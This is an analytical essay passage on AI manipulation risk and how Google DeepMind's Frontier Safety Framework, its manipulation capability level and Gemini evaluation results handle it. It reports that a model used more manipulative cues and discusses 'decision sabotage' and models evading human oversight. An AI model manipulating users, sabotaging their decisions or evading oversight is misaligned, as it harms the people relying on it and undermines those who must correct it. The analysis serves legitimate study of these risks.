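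People can also check what an assistant tells them against their families, colleagues, newspapers and own experience. Most would notice if its account of the local hospital didn't match their last visit. Small numbers of sources have also reached millions of people before. A national broadcaster can mislead a whole country, and societies have survived that, though sometimes with terrible damage. Unlike a broadcast, which anyone can record and answer, a conversation with an assistant is private, so outsiders might struggle to detect an assistant giving slightly slanted advice to everyone who asked about a new law.

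The taxonomy's approach is also easier to act on. A company can test whether its chatbot claims to be a therapist and stop it from doing so within a month. It is much less clear what an engineer should do about gradual disempowerment. Accumulative risk is also hard to test for, because a society can go a year without collapsing whether it is resilient or slowly getting weaker.

On balance, the argument shows that the size of the harm to society can't be judged from small harms to individuals. It doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, which would also require the influence to be strong, harmful, and able to outlast people's attempts to correct it. Studies that follow people for years and compare several assistants would be the most likely to resolve these questions.

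### Harmful manipulation as a severe risk

Google DeepMind has since decided that manipulation could belong among the severe risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for dangers that may come from its most capable models. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The first version appeared in May 2024, a month after the report on assistants, but manipulation got its own level only in the third version, on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes this addition as building on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, so work on harm to individual users helped produce a rule about harm on a much larger scale.

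Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if it meets these conditions:

- It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
- It can do this in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, over the course of people's interactions with it.
- One could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

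The framework doesn't specify the contexts or define "severe" numerically. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. It also says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Version 3.1 keeps the definition of the level but raises the recommended security from level 2 to "level 2+". Security here means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft or tampering. Level 2+ adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intrusions, to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

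Google argues against stricter and more expensive security because harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly and society could probably defend itself against large-scale misuse. This is reasonable advice about theft, since slow harm leaves time to respond after someone has stolen a model. But Dai and Kasirzadeh worry about slow harm because people may not respond to it, and the defences Google is counting on include the human judgement that manipulation would damage.

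#### The published test results

Google told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the first detailed results two months later. The test of effectiveness involved 610 people in the UK. Some read flashcards and the rest talked with a chatbot that could use manipulative techniques, as in the policy task of the later study by Akbulut and colleagues.

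On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. The two models did not differ significantly, though a study of 610 people could miss a modest difference. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level and wasn't near the "alert threshold", a lower mark meant to signal that a model is approaching it. The written results don't give a number for that threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model was.

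Google separately measured how often the models used manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used more of them than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google gave this increase little weight in its verdict because the level concerns misuse, and relied mainly on the test of effectiveness. It also says the framework focuses on harmful outcomes, including damage to democracy, rather than on harm to the decision-making process.

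The test also has the limitation described earlier, because it measures how far one model moves individual people, so someone has to judge what that would mean for a whole country. Google DeepMind (2026) links the level to the later study, which had 10,101 participants. A larger sample makes the estimate for one system more precise but doesn't show whether different systems push people in the same direction.

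Google has continued to test for manipulation. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to whether the model reached the manipulation level, more than it gives to the same question for biological and other mass-casualty weapons or for cyberattacks. The executive summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as ones that Google could not rule out the model approaching before safeguards. Manipulation isn't on the list, which suggests that Google considered the model safely below that level.

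In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues wrote that AI systems were not yet capable of deceiving the people who oversee them. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that one of its models was approaching the threshold at which it could get around basic oversight.

#### Dependence and value change

The framework has no level for emotional dependence or for changes in users' values. Dependence appears only where Google warns that AI researchers could come to rely on AI systems they have no good reason to trust. The manipulation level mentions beliefs and behaviour but not values. That omission is a little surprising because Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the announcement of the level, also co-wrote the 2022 study of recommender systems that shift their users' tastes.

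A change in values could still count if it altered people's behaviour and led to severe harm. But the level falls under misuse, which Google defines in terms of "threat actors" who use a model to cause harm. These would include a fraudster or a hostile government, but a company that trained its own assistant to keep people talking, and gradually changed what they cared about, would not be a threat actor in any ordinary sense.

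The part of the framework on misalignment comes closer to the concern of Kenton and colleagues. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google lists "decision sabotage" among the ways a stealthy model could cause severe harm, which would presumably include deliberately giving people bad advice. But the framework's misalignment thresholds depend on whether a model can evade oversight or speed up AI research, not on how well it can influence its users.

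Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. So far, Google has set them only for mass-casualty weapons and misalignment, though it may add others. They could also cover milder forms of manipulation, or an assistant that many users become unable to give up. Google handles less severe risks through other safety practices, so it may still be working on dependence. But without a level for dependence, no finding about it, however bad, would by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.
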